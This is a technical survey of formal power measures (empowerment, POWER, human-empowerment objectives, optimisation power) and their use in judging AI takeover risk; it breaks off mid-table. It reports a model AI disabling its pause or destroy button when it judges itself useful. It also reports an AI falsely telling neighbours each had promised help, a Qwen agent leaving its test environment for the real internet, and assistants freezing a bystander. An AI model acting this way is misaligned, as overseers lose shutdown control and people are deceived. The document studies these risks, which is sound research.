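A fixed box blocks the agent's movement, so empowerment is lowest on the squares near it. If the agent can push the box and see it, empowerment is highest on those squares, because different routes to the same square leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is the same on every square. The agent has the same effect on the world whether or not it can see the box, but empowerment gives it a reason to approach the box only if it can.

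This matters if empowerment is supposed to measure danger. A factory that can poison a river gains no empowerment from that ability if its sensors cover only the factory itself. Using the complete state of the world instead of a sensor reading avoids this, but can make the measure useless if the state includes a record of the agent's actions. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that senses every action it has taken. Each sequence of actions then leads to a different reading, so with five actions and five steps the agent scores $5 \log_2 5 \approx 11.6$ bits wherever it is. A computer that logs its own commands comes close to this, so the modeller has to decide which differences between states count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this decision explicit with a sensor that selects the parts of the state the agent cares to control.

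The horizon, $n$, can also reverse a ranking. With a horizon of one step, an agent in the middle of a small plus-shaped room of five squares can reach all five (2.32 bits), while an agent in the middle of a long corridor can reach three (1.58 bits). With a horizon of five steps, the agent in the room can still reach only five squares, but the agent in the corridor can reach eleven (3.46 bits).

Empowerment can stop distinguishing between places when the horizon is too long. In Klyubin and colleagues' maze of 100 squares, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits and is higher in well-connected places. Salge and colleagues point out that with a horizon of 100 steps the agent could reach any square from any other, so every square would score $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do and see everything has no reason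 to prefer one place to another.

### Plans, knowledge and other people

The formula above is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes all its actions in advance. In a closed-loop version, later actions can depend on what the agent senses after it starts. Suppose a robot can move a lever that controls a lamp, but a coin toss decides whether "up" means on or off, and the robot sees the wiring only after it has started moving. If it has to fix its movements in advance, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whatever it plans, so its empowerment over the lamp is 0. If its plan can be "look at the wiring, then turn the lamp on", it controls the lamp completely and its empowerment is 1 bit. A second lever, with known wiring but the opposite of its intended effect 10% of the time, gives 0.53 bits in both versions. The second lever therefore gives the robot more empowerment than the first under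 open-loop plans, but less under closed-loop ones.

Feedback never lowers the score, since a closed-loop plan can always ignore what the agent sees. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most settings while requiring much more computation, and most of the work they reviewed used open-loop plans. A small difference is plausible for a maze that never changes, but less so for an agent that reads a web page before deciding what to click.

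The agent's knowledge at the start matters for the same reason. If the robot knows the wiring before it plans, its empowerment is 1 bit even with an open-loop plan. Salge and colleagues distinguish the empowerment of an agent that can't tell which state the world is in from the average empowerment of one that can. The first never exceeds the second, and in the lever example the first is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit. So a designer who calculates empowerment from the true state may credit an agent with control it can't use.

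The last of these choices is how other agents behave. Suppose the robot's arm never slips, but a colleague sometimes moves the vase to the other place afterwards. If the colleague does this 10% of the time, the robot has 0.53 bits of empowerment, and if it happens half the time, the robot has none. But if the colleague always moves the vase, the robot has the full 1 bit, because it can get the vase onto the shelf by putting it on the table. The robot therefore loses empowerment when the colleague is unpredictable, but not when the colleague reliably undoes what it did. In simulations with several agents, *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* found that interacting with an agent whose behaviour is hard to predict lowers empowerment, so agents that maximise empowerment avoid collisions.

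These calculations consider every action the robot could take but assume that the colleague's habits stay the same. However, a colleague who noticed the trick with the table might well stop moving the vase.

### Swapping one option for another

Empowerment falls when an agent loses options, so Krakovna and colleagues considered using it in an impact measure. They found that rewarding an agent for high empowerment would discourage it from breaking things but would also encourage it to interfere. For example, the agent might stop someone from eating a dish of sushi, because more states are reachable while the sushi is uneaten.

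Penalising only the loss of empowerment relative to a baseline state might avoid this, but it would let the agent swap one option for another without a penalty. In their example, the agent replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase. Suppose the world has five states and the agent could have reached the first four from the baseline. After the swap, it can reach the last four. Its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits in both cases, so the penalty is zero. Relative reachability, without discounting, gives a penalty of 1/5 because one of the five states is no longer reachable.

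Relative reachability and attainable utility compare the two situations one state or one goal at a time, then average the differences. Empowerment reduces each situation to a single number before comparing them, so a gain can cancel a loss. This can also happen with POWER. If the goal distribution treats all states alike, an agent that loses one option and gains an equivalent one has the same POWER as before.

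A measure that misses the swap is inadequate for someone who wants their sushi left alone, but it may be good enough for someone who wants to know whether a machine is gaining control.

### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

Turner and colleagues argue in an appendix that POWER measures control in an MDP better than empowerment does, partly because empowerment can fail to converge as the horizon grows. Suppose an agent has to leave its starting state for one of two others, then return, then choose again, and so on forever. Its empowerment is 1 bit when the horizon is an odd number of steps, because it can end in either of two states, and 0 when the number is even, because it is always back at the start. Its POWER does converge, because POWER depends on rewards at every step. With independent uniform rewards, it approaches 7/12, or about 0.58, as the discount factor approaches 1.

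They also describe two situations that tie on empowerment at every horizon even though one gives the agent more control. A simple version has two steps. In one world, the agent chooses left or right once, and that choice determines its position after each step. In the other, it chooses left or right at each step. Both worlds offer two possible positions after one step and two after two steps, so empowerment is 1 bit at both horizons in either world. But if a goal gives a reward of 1 for being on the left after the first step and 1 for being on the right after the second, the agent can earn both rewards in the second world and only one in the first.

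These objections apply to versions of empowerment that use only the final sensor reading. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could instead measure the capacity from actions to whole trajectories (full sequences of states). The first world then has two possible trajectories (1 bit) and the second has four (2 bits). Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define empowerment over trajectories and allow closed-loop plans, so their version separates the two worlds, but it still needs a horizon. POWER needs a discount factor, which is equally a choice about how far ahead to look, although in an MDP the discount factor is already part of the agent's description.

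### Measuring the influence of language models

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, apply these ideas to language models that browse websites and use software tools. They want a measure of general ability that doesn't require people to write a goal and a scoring rule for every task. What they call effective empowerment is

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[ I(a_t;\, s_* \mid s_t) \big]$$

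where $\pi$ is the model's own policy and $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later. The formula has no maximum over action distributions, so it measures the influence the model exercises and not its capacity.

Counting how often each action leads to each state doesn't work well on text, because "agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as different states. The EELMA method first converts text into short lists of numbers that are similar for similar descriptions. It then learns to score how likely a later observation is, with and without knowledge of the action, and averages the difference between the two scores. For example, if a page appears later with probability 0.4 after a certain click and 0.1 on average, that case contributes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

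The estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly calculated values in two text games, one that involves moving around a grid of boxes and the other the Tower of Hanoi. The method is less reliable when the wording varies. The main text reports a typical error of 0.127 bits for reworded Tower of Hanoi positions, which is hard to reconcile with an appendix that gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits where the true average is 0.295.

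Effective empowerment mostly rose and fell with performance in the games. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. They calculated capacity only in these games, for comparison. As they added boxes or disks, the models used a smaller share of the influence available to them and earned less reward.

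The results on more realistic tasks are mixed. In WebArena, a set of copies of real websites, four models' scores correlated with their rewards at 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites. Across all 16 model-site pairs, the correlation was 0.39, which is higher than for simple measures of how varied the behaviour was but could easily be chance with so few points. In simulated customer service for an airline, three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as their rewards. In the retail version, where the models passed only 3–7% of tasks, the order reversed. The smaller models invented many different invalid commands and got many different error messages, which counts as influence.

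On the copy of Reddit, a Qwen model did badly but had a fairly high empowerment score, because in about 40% of its runs it left the test environment and went to outside websites, mostly the real Reddit. Song and colleagues say this inflated the estimate. That is true if the estimate is meant to measure skill at the task, but someone monitoring the model for safety would want to know that its actions were reaching the open internet.

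They also tested whether the measure could detect newly gained access. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the model had to find the username and password on another page. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second number reflects estimation error, but the difference between the two was statistically significant. The difference was clear for passwords but not significant for usernames, which had few invalid examples.

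### The baseline in the language-model estimates

Effective empowerment compares what happens after a model's action with what usually happens after the model has been in the same state, so the baseline is the model's own usual behavior. A model that deletes a database every time it gets access to one scores zero for the deletion, while a model that deletes it half the time scores up to 1 bit.

Those habits depend on what the experimenters ask for. In the grid, Song and colleagues gave the agent a random destination in each run, and the estimator saw only positions and moves. An agent bound for the top right corner may go right now and up later, so its first move helps to predict its later position partly because the same goal explains both. At the extreme, an agent that first announced its destination would get credit for the announcement, even if it would have gone to the same place in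 silence. The headlamp and rain example has the same problem. Agreement with the direct calculation doesn't rule this problem out, because that calculation also uses observed actions instead of forced ones.

The argument for using effective empowerment as a measure of ability also relies on a goal distribution. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that gives a lower bound on an agent's average reward in terms of its empowerment. The theorem assumes that rewards are uniformly distributed over states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it tends to choose actions with higher expected reward. Empowerment can be estimated without specifying any goals, but anyone who interprets the estimate as general ability is assuming a distribution over goals.

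Capacity is more relevant than exercised influence for a model that has the administrator's password and has never misused it, because its exercised influence would be low until it did something new. Capacity is also much harder to measure. In a game with a few legal moves, one can estimate the result of each, but a model at a keyboard can type any text, and its past runs contain only the commands it chose to try.

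## When human power is measured, whose behaviour is held fixed?

An AI system's gain in power and people's loss of power can each happen without the other. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes a takeover as involving both, with AI systems seizing power in a way that disempowers humans. A measure of the AI's power alone could miss a slow loss of human control in which no single step looks important. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give this as a reason to measure the power people keep.

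A person's power depends partly on what the AI will do, so a measure of that power takes the AI's policy as given. It also needs a model of how the person would act and a family of goals they might hold. Suppose a person can ask a robot to put a vase on the shelf or the table, and the robot always uses the other place. Someone who knows this can get the vase wherever they like by asking for the opposite, while someone who doesn't know asks for the place they want and never gets it. The robot is the same in both cases, so the difference in power comes entirely from the model of the person.

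### The chance of attaining each goal

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a measure of human power for an AI to maximise. A goal is a set of states in which the person has what they wanted, such as all the states with the vase on the shelf. These are goals people might have, whereas POWER averages over goals the AI might have. The AI does not form beliefs about which goal anyone actually holds.

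For each goal $g$, the measure asks how likely person $h$ would be to attain it if they pursued it. This capability, $C_h^g(s)$, is 1 in states where the goal holds and 0 if the world ends without it. In every other state it is

$$C_h^g(s) = \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big]$$

The average is over next states $s'$, given that the person pursues $g$, the AI follows its policy, and everyone else acts as the model predicts. It is also taken over everyone else's possible goals. If the robot delivers the vase to the requested place after two steps with probability 0.9, the capability at $\gamma_h = 0.99$ is $0.9 \times 0.99^2 = 0.88$.

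Capability depends on the AI's policy, but the AI chooses its policy to increase people's power, which makes the calculation circular. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by assuming that the world has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one. The AI can then work backwards from the end, so its later behaviour is already settled when it evaluates an earlier state.

### From one goal to everyone's power

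Individual power combines a person's capabilities across all their possible goals:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who is certain to attain any one of $k$ goals they choose has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. The exponent $\zeta$ must be above 1, so the measure favours reliable options over uncertain ones. The table shows the effect at $\zeta = 2$. For simplicity, it ignores discounting and any goal already met at the start.

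| The robot | Chance of the shelf, if wanted | Chance of the table, if wanted | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| follows every request | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| follows 90% of requests and otherwise drops the vase | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 bits |
| always uses the shelf | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 bit |

Heitzig and Potham prefer $\zeta = 2$ because it makes the scale symmetrical, with full control over $k$ outcomes scoring $\log_2 k$ and pure chance scoring $-\log_2 k$. Their reason is mathematical neatness, but a different exponent would change how much the robot's 10% failure rate matters.

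Two more steps combine the power of different people and then the power at different times:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}$$

$P$ is everyone's power at one moment and $L$ is the long-term total the AI tries to raise. The parameters $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ set how strongly the measure penalises inequality between people, inequality over time, and uncertainty.

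Heitzig and Potham derive much of this from axioms, but not all of it.

| Step | Main axioms | What they force | What the designer still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | Capability depends only on the chances of different capabilities at the next step, and a part that two situations share doesn't affect their order | An average over next states, up to two increasing transformations | The plain average with a constant discount |
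| One person: inner formula | Goal labels don't matter, unreachable goals add nothing, reliable options count for more, and discounting all goals equally changes no ranking | A sum of capabilities raised to a power above 1 | The value of $\zeta$ |
| One person: logarithm | Power adds up across two unconnected situations | The logarithm | The unit |
| Everyone | Nobody has special status, adding an all-powerful person changes nothing, equal discounting changes no ranking, and either transfers to weaker people help or some losses are beyond compensation | A sum of terms of the form $-2^{-\xi I_h}$ | The value of $\xi$ |
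| Time and chance | Similar axioms, plus a preference for earlier power | One of three forms at each step | The form that penalises unevenness or uncertainty |

The strength of the protection for the weakest depends on $\xi$. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and $\xi = 1$. The sum is $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$, so $P = 0$. If the AI removes one person's last choice, that person's term rises to 1, and $P$ is negative however much the other gains. With three people who start with 1 bit each, the protection fails, because $P$ increases despite one person's loss if the other two each end up with more than 2 bits. In general, Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to $k$ others with 1 bit each can make up for the loss if $k \le 2^\xi - 1$. Protecting one person against gains to eight billion others would take a $\xi$ of about 33.

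The measure scores a state without a comparison world, but a designer could add one. Heitzig and Potham mention a rule that $L$ must never fall below its initial level, which would make the starting state the baseline. They warn that the AI might be unable to satisfy such a rule.

### From attaining goals to influencing the world

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. Imagine an observer who knows the family of goals but not which one the person has, and who watches everything that happens. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal $G$ and the trajectory $\tau$, or how much the observer learns about the goal. For a fixed AI policy and a fixed number of steps, they prove that

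$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G; \tau) \;\le\; I(A \to \tau) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

The last term is the person's empowerment, calculated over closed-loop plans and whole trajectories. The term before it, directed information, measures the influence the person exercises, counting at each step only the actions taken so far. Like any exercised influence, it can't exceed empowerment. Revelation can't exceed directed information, because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions.

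The floor, $B$, comes from a simple way of guessing. The observer assumes that the person wanted whichever goal came true. With $N$ equally likely goals, this guess is right with probability at least $2^{I_h}/N$, so its error rate is at most $p = 1 - 2^{I_h}/N$. Fano's inequality, a standard result linking error rates to remaining uncertainty, then gives

$$B = \log_2 N - h(p) - p \log_2(N-1)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The floor is 0 if individual power is negative. The argument requires that no trajectory satisfies two goals and that no goal holds at the start, which departs from Heitzig and Potham's definition.

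An AI that raises individual power therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the other three quantities. The reverse fails, as two examples show.

In one example, a person has three steps, a board of seven switches and four rooms they could enter. Entering each room is a goal, and there are no other goals. One AI policy makes the switches work but locks the rooms, while the other opens the rooms and freezes the switches.

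| | Switches work, rooms locked | Rooms open, switches frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of attaining each goal | 0 | 1 |

With working switches, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each of the three steps, so there are $8^3 = 512$ possible trajectories, or 9 bits. With open rooms, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of the three steps or stay out, so there are only 13 trajectories. An AI that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore lock the rooms.

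The switches are worthless only because no goal in the family involves them. If they controlled the lights, the board would be worth something, though locking the rooms might still be wrong. A sensor that detected only the person's location would also reverse the empowerment ranking, since the person can't change their location while the rooms are locked. The goal family therefore determines which differences in the world count, as the choice of sensor does for empowerment.

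The other example has two goals and an interface that delivers the requested one 90% of the time. Otherwise, it fails in a way that doesn't depend on the request. An observer learns the goal whenever the interface works, so revelation is 0.9 bits. If the two outcomes are swapped, so that each request produces the outcome meant for the other, revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal just as easily. But the person never gets what they want, and with $\zeta = 1$, the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

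This is the faulty robot again, and the fall to zero assumes that the person keeps making the same requests. If they could discover the swap and ask for the opposite, each capability would return to 0.9. Whether a rewired interface takes away someone's power or only inconveniences them briefly depends on how quickly they learn, which the example holds fixed.

### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person chooses one of eight actions, and each action can lead to five outcomes, with random probabilities. Each outcome is a goal, and the person always picks the action most likely to produce the one they want. Averaged across states, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation was 0.497 bits and the floor was 0.274 bits.

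The same state ranked highest on both empowerment and revelation in 57.8% of environments, and on both revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Here the floor ranks states in the same order as individual power. The paper compares this agreement with a coin flip, which understates it, because two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time. Near misses were also common, as the state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for revelation.

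But the set-up makes agreement more likely, because people care about every outcome and no interface is rewired. Agreement also fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew. The simulations show that the measures often give similar rankings when neither of the problems in the examples can occur. That gives little reassurance when we don't know whether those problems can occur.

A second lower bound on revelation is easier to estimate in a deployed system because it needs no model of how people would pursue goals they don't have. It compares how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with a baseline, which is how often an interaction would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. Suppose there are four goals, people attain the one they want 80% of the time, and the average interaction satisfies 1.2 goals. The baseline is then $1.2/4 = 0.3$, and the bound is 0.77 bits. Calculating it requires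 records of what people wanted as well as what happened.

The bound can also be positive when people do worse than chance, so anyone using it has to check whether they do better or worse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend it only for monitoring, because rewarding a system for its score would corrupt the measure.

### What an AI would do to increase human power

Heitzig and Potham's AI favours actions that lead to higher $L$ but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, in case the measure misses something important about power. They work out the AI's behaviour in several small models.

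Some results are reassuring and depend on treating people as fallible. If the AI can choose how many options to offer, it offers about $(e^{\beta_h} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$ options, where $\beta_h$ measures how reliably the person picks the option that serves their goal. At $\zeta = 2$, it offers about 19 options for $\beta_h = 3$ and about six for $\beta_h = 2$. An AI maximising empowerment would offer as many as possible.

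The AI also asks for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and $\gamma_h = 0.99$, asking once raises their capability from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay. This assumes that each mistake is independent, but someone who has misunderstood what a command does will also confirm it.

An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), models people as expecting the worst action that the AI hasn't ruled out. The paper states that this assumption isn't meant to be realistic. It gives the AI a reason to make binding commitments, because people can plan better once the AI has ruled out bad behaviour. The model of human behaviour is therefore partly a tool for shaping the AI. In a test on a small grid with one person behind a locked door, the AI learned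 to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way in all five runs. The measure can therefore produce helpful behaviour, but this test gave the AI little opportunity to do anything else.

**Pausing and destroying the AI.** In the 2026 paper's model, a working pause button adds 1 bit to the person's power, and the AI's help adds $d$ bits while it is running. The AI assumes that the person will pause it on a fixed share $p$ of steps, and it can disable the button. Applying the definition of $L$ with $\xi\eta = 1$, the AI prefers a working pause button to none if

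$$\gamma_r\, p < \frac{1}{2^d - 1}$$

At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, an AI that adds 2 bits accepts being paused on up to about a third of steps, but one that adds 10 bits accepts it on only about one in 1,000. Heitzig and Potham's calculation gives a limit of about 1 in 11 for 10 bits, but it weights each state by a power of its bits instead of by the $2^{-\eta P}$ that their definition requires. Under either weighting, an AI is less willing to be paused when it thinks it is more useful.

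Destruction is worse by this measure because the person loses the AI's help permanently. With $d = 2$ and a pause on 10% of steps, the AI leaves the destroy button working only if the person would press it on fewer than about one step in 1,000.

This result follows from two fixed assumptions. The chance that people press the button is the same whether the AI is working well or badly, so a press is no evidence that something is wrong. The AI also takes its own future helpfulness as given. If a faulty model makes it overestimate $d$, it will disable the button when people most need it.

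*Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* takes the opposite approach and lets the AI's later policy vary. It measures the maximum mutual information between the human's policy and the AI's policy at a later time. This would be 2 bits if a person could switch the AI to any of four policies, and 0 if the AI ignored all correction. But relabelling the policies doesn't change mutual information, so an AI that always adopted a different policy from the one the person chose could still score 2 bits.

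**Influencing what people believe.** Heitzig and Potham expect that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another. Suppose two neighbours each want a shared path cleared, but each will do half the work only if they expect the other to do the rest. If neither expects the other to help, the AI can get the path cleared and raise both people's power by falsely telling each that the other has promised to help. The measure holds their possible goals fixed but lets the AI change their beliefs, and it counts only whether they would attain their goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for differences between what people believe about others and what the AI predicts.

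Heitzig and Potham's formula doesn't include the AI's own power. An AI that shares its research may gain far more power than the people it is helping if only it can understand most of the results. The measure also counts the AI's future help as part of people's power, so it doesn't penalise making people dependent on an AI that is expected to keep working. Heitzig and Potham propose making the AI assume a small chance that it will break down or start trying to minimise human power.

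The choice of goals affects the score, because a list can include many versions of one goal and few of another. If it includes 16 ways of arranging the cushions, control over the cushions is worth up to 4 bits. Heitzig and Potham recognise that this leaves room for error and manipulation, and suggest making every state of the world model a goal instead. That removes the separate list, but the score then depends, as POWER does, on how finely the model divides the world.

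### Power for one person at another's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that helps one user on a five-by-five grid that also contains a bystander. The user and the bystander each walk to their own goals, and boxes can block their way. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment (the influence the user's actions actually have) and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

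The table shows how often the bystander was worse off, with 100 random layouts for each type of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Their definition counts any loss, however small, so these figures don't measure how much influence bystanders lost. The two kinds of training differed significantly only in the last two rows.

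Yang and colleagues think the large difference in the last row comes from how each assistant models the bystander. When the first assistant calculates the user's empowerment, it assumes the bystander moves at random, so it plans around those movements. The second treats the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal, and freezing the bystander removes the interference. Neither objective gives any value to the bystander's influence.

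Another experiment added the bystander's empowerment to the user's in the assistant's objective. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward.

In a simple sum, one person's gain offsets another's equal loss, so 3 bits for the user and 1 for the bystander score the same as 2 bits each. Heitzig and Potham's $P$, at $\xi = 1$, is 0.68 for the first split and 1 for the second. Their grid experiment had only one person, so it doesn't test whether using $P$ would protect a bystander in practice.

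In one of Yang and colleagues' layouts, a box traps the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant learns to leave the box there. The assistant has done the bystander no harm if the baseline is an assistant that does nothing, but it has disempowered them if the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, because that one would sometimes let the bystander out.

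## What would have happened without any optimisation?

An assistant that acts at random is a useful baseline for one that pursues a goal, because it shows what happens without optimisation. Optimisation power extends this comparison to any outcomes that an agent can rank, using the default distribution of outcomes as the baseline.

The simplest default in *Measuring Optimization Power* is to count the outcomes in a finite set, which amounts to treating them as equally likely. The table does this for eight outcomes.

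| Achieved outcome | Outcomes at least as good | Share of the total | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Second best | 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Fourth best | 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Worst | 8 | 1 | 0 bits |

The scores for unrelated tasks can be added together. An agent that hits a target of 1/4 in one task (2 bits) and 1/8 in another (3 bits) has hit a joint target of 1/32, which scores $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits.

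The score describes an outcome, not the ability behind it, so someone who wins the lottery by luck scores as highly as someone who rigs the draw. A foolish king can also outscore a brilliant peasant, because more people carry out the king's wishes.

### From counting outcomes to weighting them

Suppose an agent has to print a whole number, zero or above, and wants it to be as small as possible, so it prints 0. If the printer allows up to ten digits, there are $10^{10}$ possible numbers and the answer scores 33 bits. If the printer allows twenty digits, the same answer scores 66 bits, although the task is no harder. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised the general objection that the score seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem space.

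*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post by MacDermott and Oldenziel, weights the outcomes by the default distribution $p$ instead of counting them:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

The sum covers every outcome $y$ that the agent ranks at least as high as the achieved outcome $x$. If an idle printer produces a 0 half the time, printing 0 scores 1 bit whatever the digit limit. But if the default gives every printable number the same probability, the result is the same as counting, and the same objection applies. Weighting therefore solves the printer problem only if there is a reason to prefer one default to another.

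People often disagree about how impressive a result is because they compare it with different baselines. Yudkowsky notes that people give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, because it doesn't seem improbable, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. Suppose a random player would find a move at least as good as a particular chess move one time in 32, and a club player would do so one time in two. That move scores 5 bits against the random player and 1 bit against the club player. Yudkowsky thought many people in 2008 believed AI had made no progress partly because they were comparing it with a competent human rather than with random noise.

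One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the default is nearly the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and anyone who can write down default probabilities that reflect this difference has already worked out how hard the task is.

Another commenter objected that the score depends on what the observer knows. Someone who understands an agent completely can predict everything it does, so nothing it achieves would surprise them. The reply was that the default distribution is what the observer would expect if there were no optimiser, rather than everything they believe. This assumes that the observer can imagine the world without the optimiser, which is difficult when the optimiser is part of that world.

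Yudkowsky also treats a high score as strong evidence that an optimiser is present. That usually works, but the strength of the evidence also depends on how likely the result would be with an optimiser. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits would then show that no optimiser was at work, even though a result that good has a default probability of only 1 in 1,024.

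### When a ranking isn't enough

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, which matters when an agent takes risks. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, and each has a default probability of 1/3. The worst outcome scores 0 bits, the middle one scores $\log_2 1.5$ (0.58) and the best scores $\log_2 3$ (1.58). MacDermott and Oldenziel score an action by averaging over the outcomes it might lead to, so an action that guarantees the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits. A gamble with an even chance of the best and the worst scores 0.79, although its expected utility is 2, compared with 3 for the guaranteed outcome.

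The default itself scores 0.72 bits on average. That is higher than the score for a guaranteed utility of 3, even though 3 is better than the default's expected utility of 2.33. So an agent can improve on doing nothing and still get a lower score.

Alex Altair, who had worked on the same problem, argued in the comments that agents need utilities to choose between risky actions, but that optimisation only concerns movement up a ranking, which we can identify without utilities. On this view, the problem in the three-outcome case comes from averaging over gambles, and the score for a definite outcome is fine. But a measure for AI systems has to handle risky actions, since those systems mostly choose between such actions.

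*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include utilities by measuring each one from the worst outcome, then calculating how much of the default total comes from outcomes at least as good as the achieved one. In the example, the default total is 7/3, of which 4/3 comes from the best outcome, so the best outcome scores $\log_2(7/4)$, or 0.81 bits. Adding an outcome with a utility of −1,000 that can never happen raises the score to 1.58 bits, although an impossible outcome shouldn't affect it. The post says this pushes the score towards zero, but under its own definition the score moves towards Yudkowsky's original figure.

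The post also considers converting utilities into probabilities, so that the results of a better action take fewer bits to describe. The number of bits saved equals the units of utility gained, so doubling every utility doubles the score, even though the choice of units is arbitrary.

### Six requirements that leave only expected utility

MacDermott and Oldenziel then said that a measure should depend on the default distribution $p$, the distribution $p_a$ that follows from action $a$, and the utility function $u$.

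| Requirement | Meaning | Yudkowsky's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Tiny changes in probabilities or utilities never make the score jump | Fails |
| Invariance to scale | Multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes nothing | Passes |
| Invariance to translation | Adding the same number to every utility changes nothing | Passes |
| Zero for no gain | An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores 0 | Fails |
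| Strict monotonicity | Higher expected utility always means a higher score | Fails |
| Convex-linearity | Choosing between two actions by coin toss scores the average of the two | Passes |
| Interesting and not weird | The measure adds something to expected utility and has no odd dependencies | Open to judgement |

They proved that a measure meets the first six only if it is the expected value of a rescaled utility function, shifted so that the default scores 0. The argument is short. Convex-linearity means that the score is an average of numbers attached to outcomes. Strict monotonicity means that these numbers rank every gamble in the same order as the utilities do. By a standard theorem of decision theory, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, the numbers must then be the utilities themselves, apart from a choice of scale and zero point. The requirement of zero for no gain fixes the zero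 point. (We have to leave out agents that are indifferent between all outcomes, because continuity and invariance to scale conflict there.)

In the example, we could choose a scale on which the best and worst outcomes are 1 apart. The guaranteed 3 then scores $(3 - 7/3)/4$, or 0.17, and the gamble scores −0.08. These scores are in the right order, but they add no information beyond expected utility. The proof makes an interesting measure that meets all six requirements seem unlikely, but it doesn't rule one out, because the scale can depend on the default in complicated ways.

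Whether to keep strict monotonicity depends on what the measure is for. One reader of the work pointed out that getting away with an armed robbery may take more skill than getting a menial job but bring in less money. The robbery should score higher if the goal is to measure difficulty, but not if the goal is to measure useful results. The first six requirements assume that the goal is to measure useful results.

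### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up convex-linearity instead. His measure starts from the size of the disturbance to the default distribution, regardless of anyone's goals, and counts only as much of it as the result required:

$$OP_G = \min_{p'} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p')$$

The minimum is over all distributions $p'$ with at least as much expected utility as $p_a$. The disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

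$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{p'(x)}$$

which is 0 if the two distributions are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

For the action that guarantees a utility of 3, the distribution closest to the default with the same expected utility gives the utilities 0, 3 and 4 probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. It disturbs the default by only 0.14 bits, so the action scores 0.14. Making the outcome certain disturbed the default far more than that, but the score leaves out the extra disturbance.

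An action that lowers expected utility gets a negative score. The size of that score is the least disturbance that would make the action's results as good as the default. The table compares the measures.

| Action | Expected utility | Yudkowsky | Rescaled expected utility | Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
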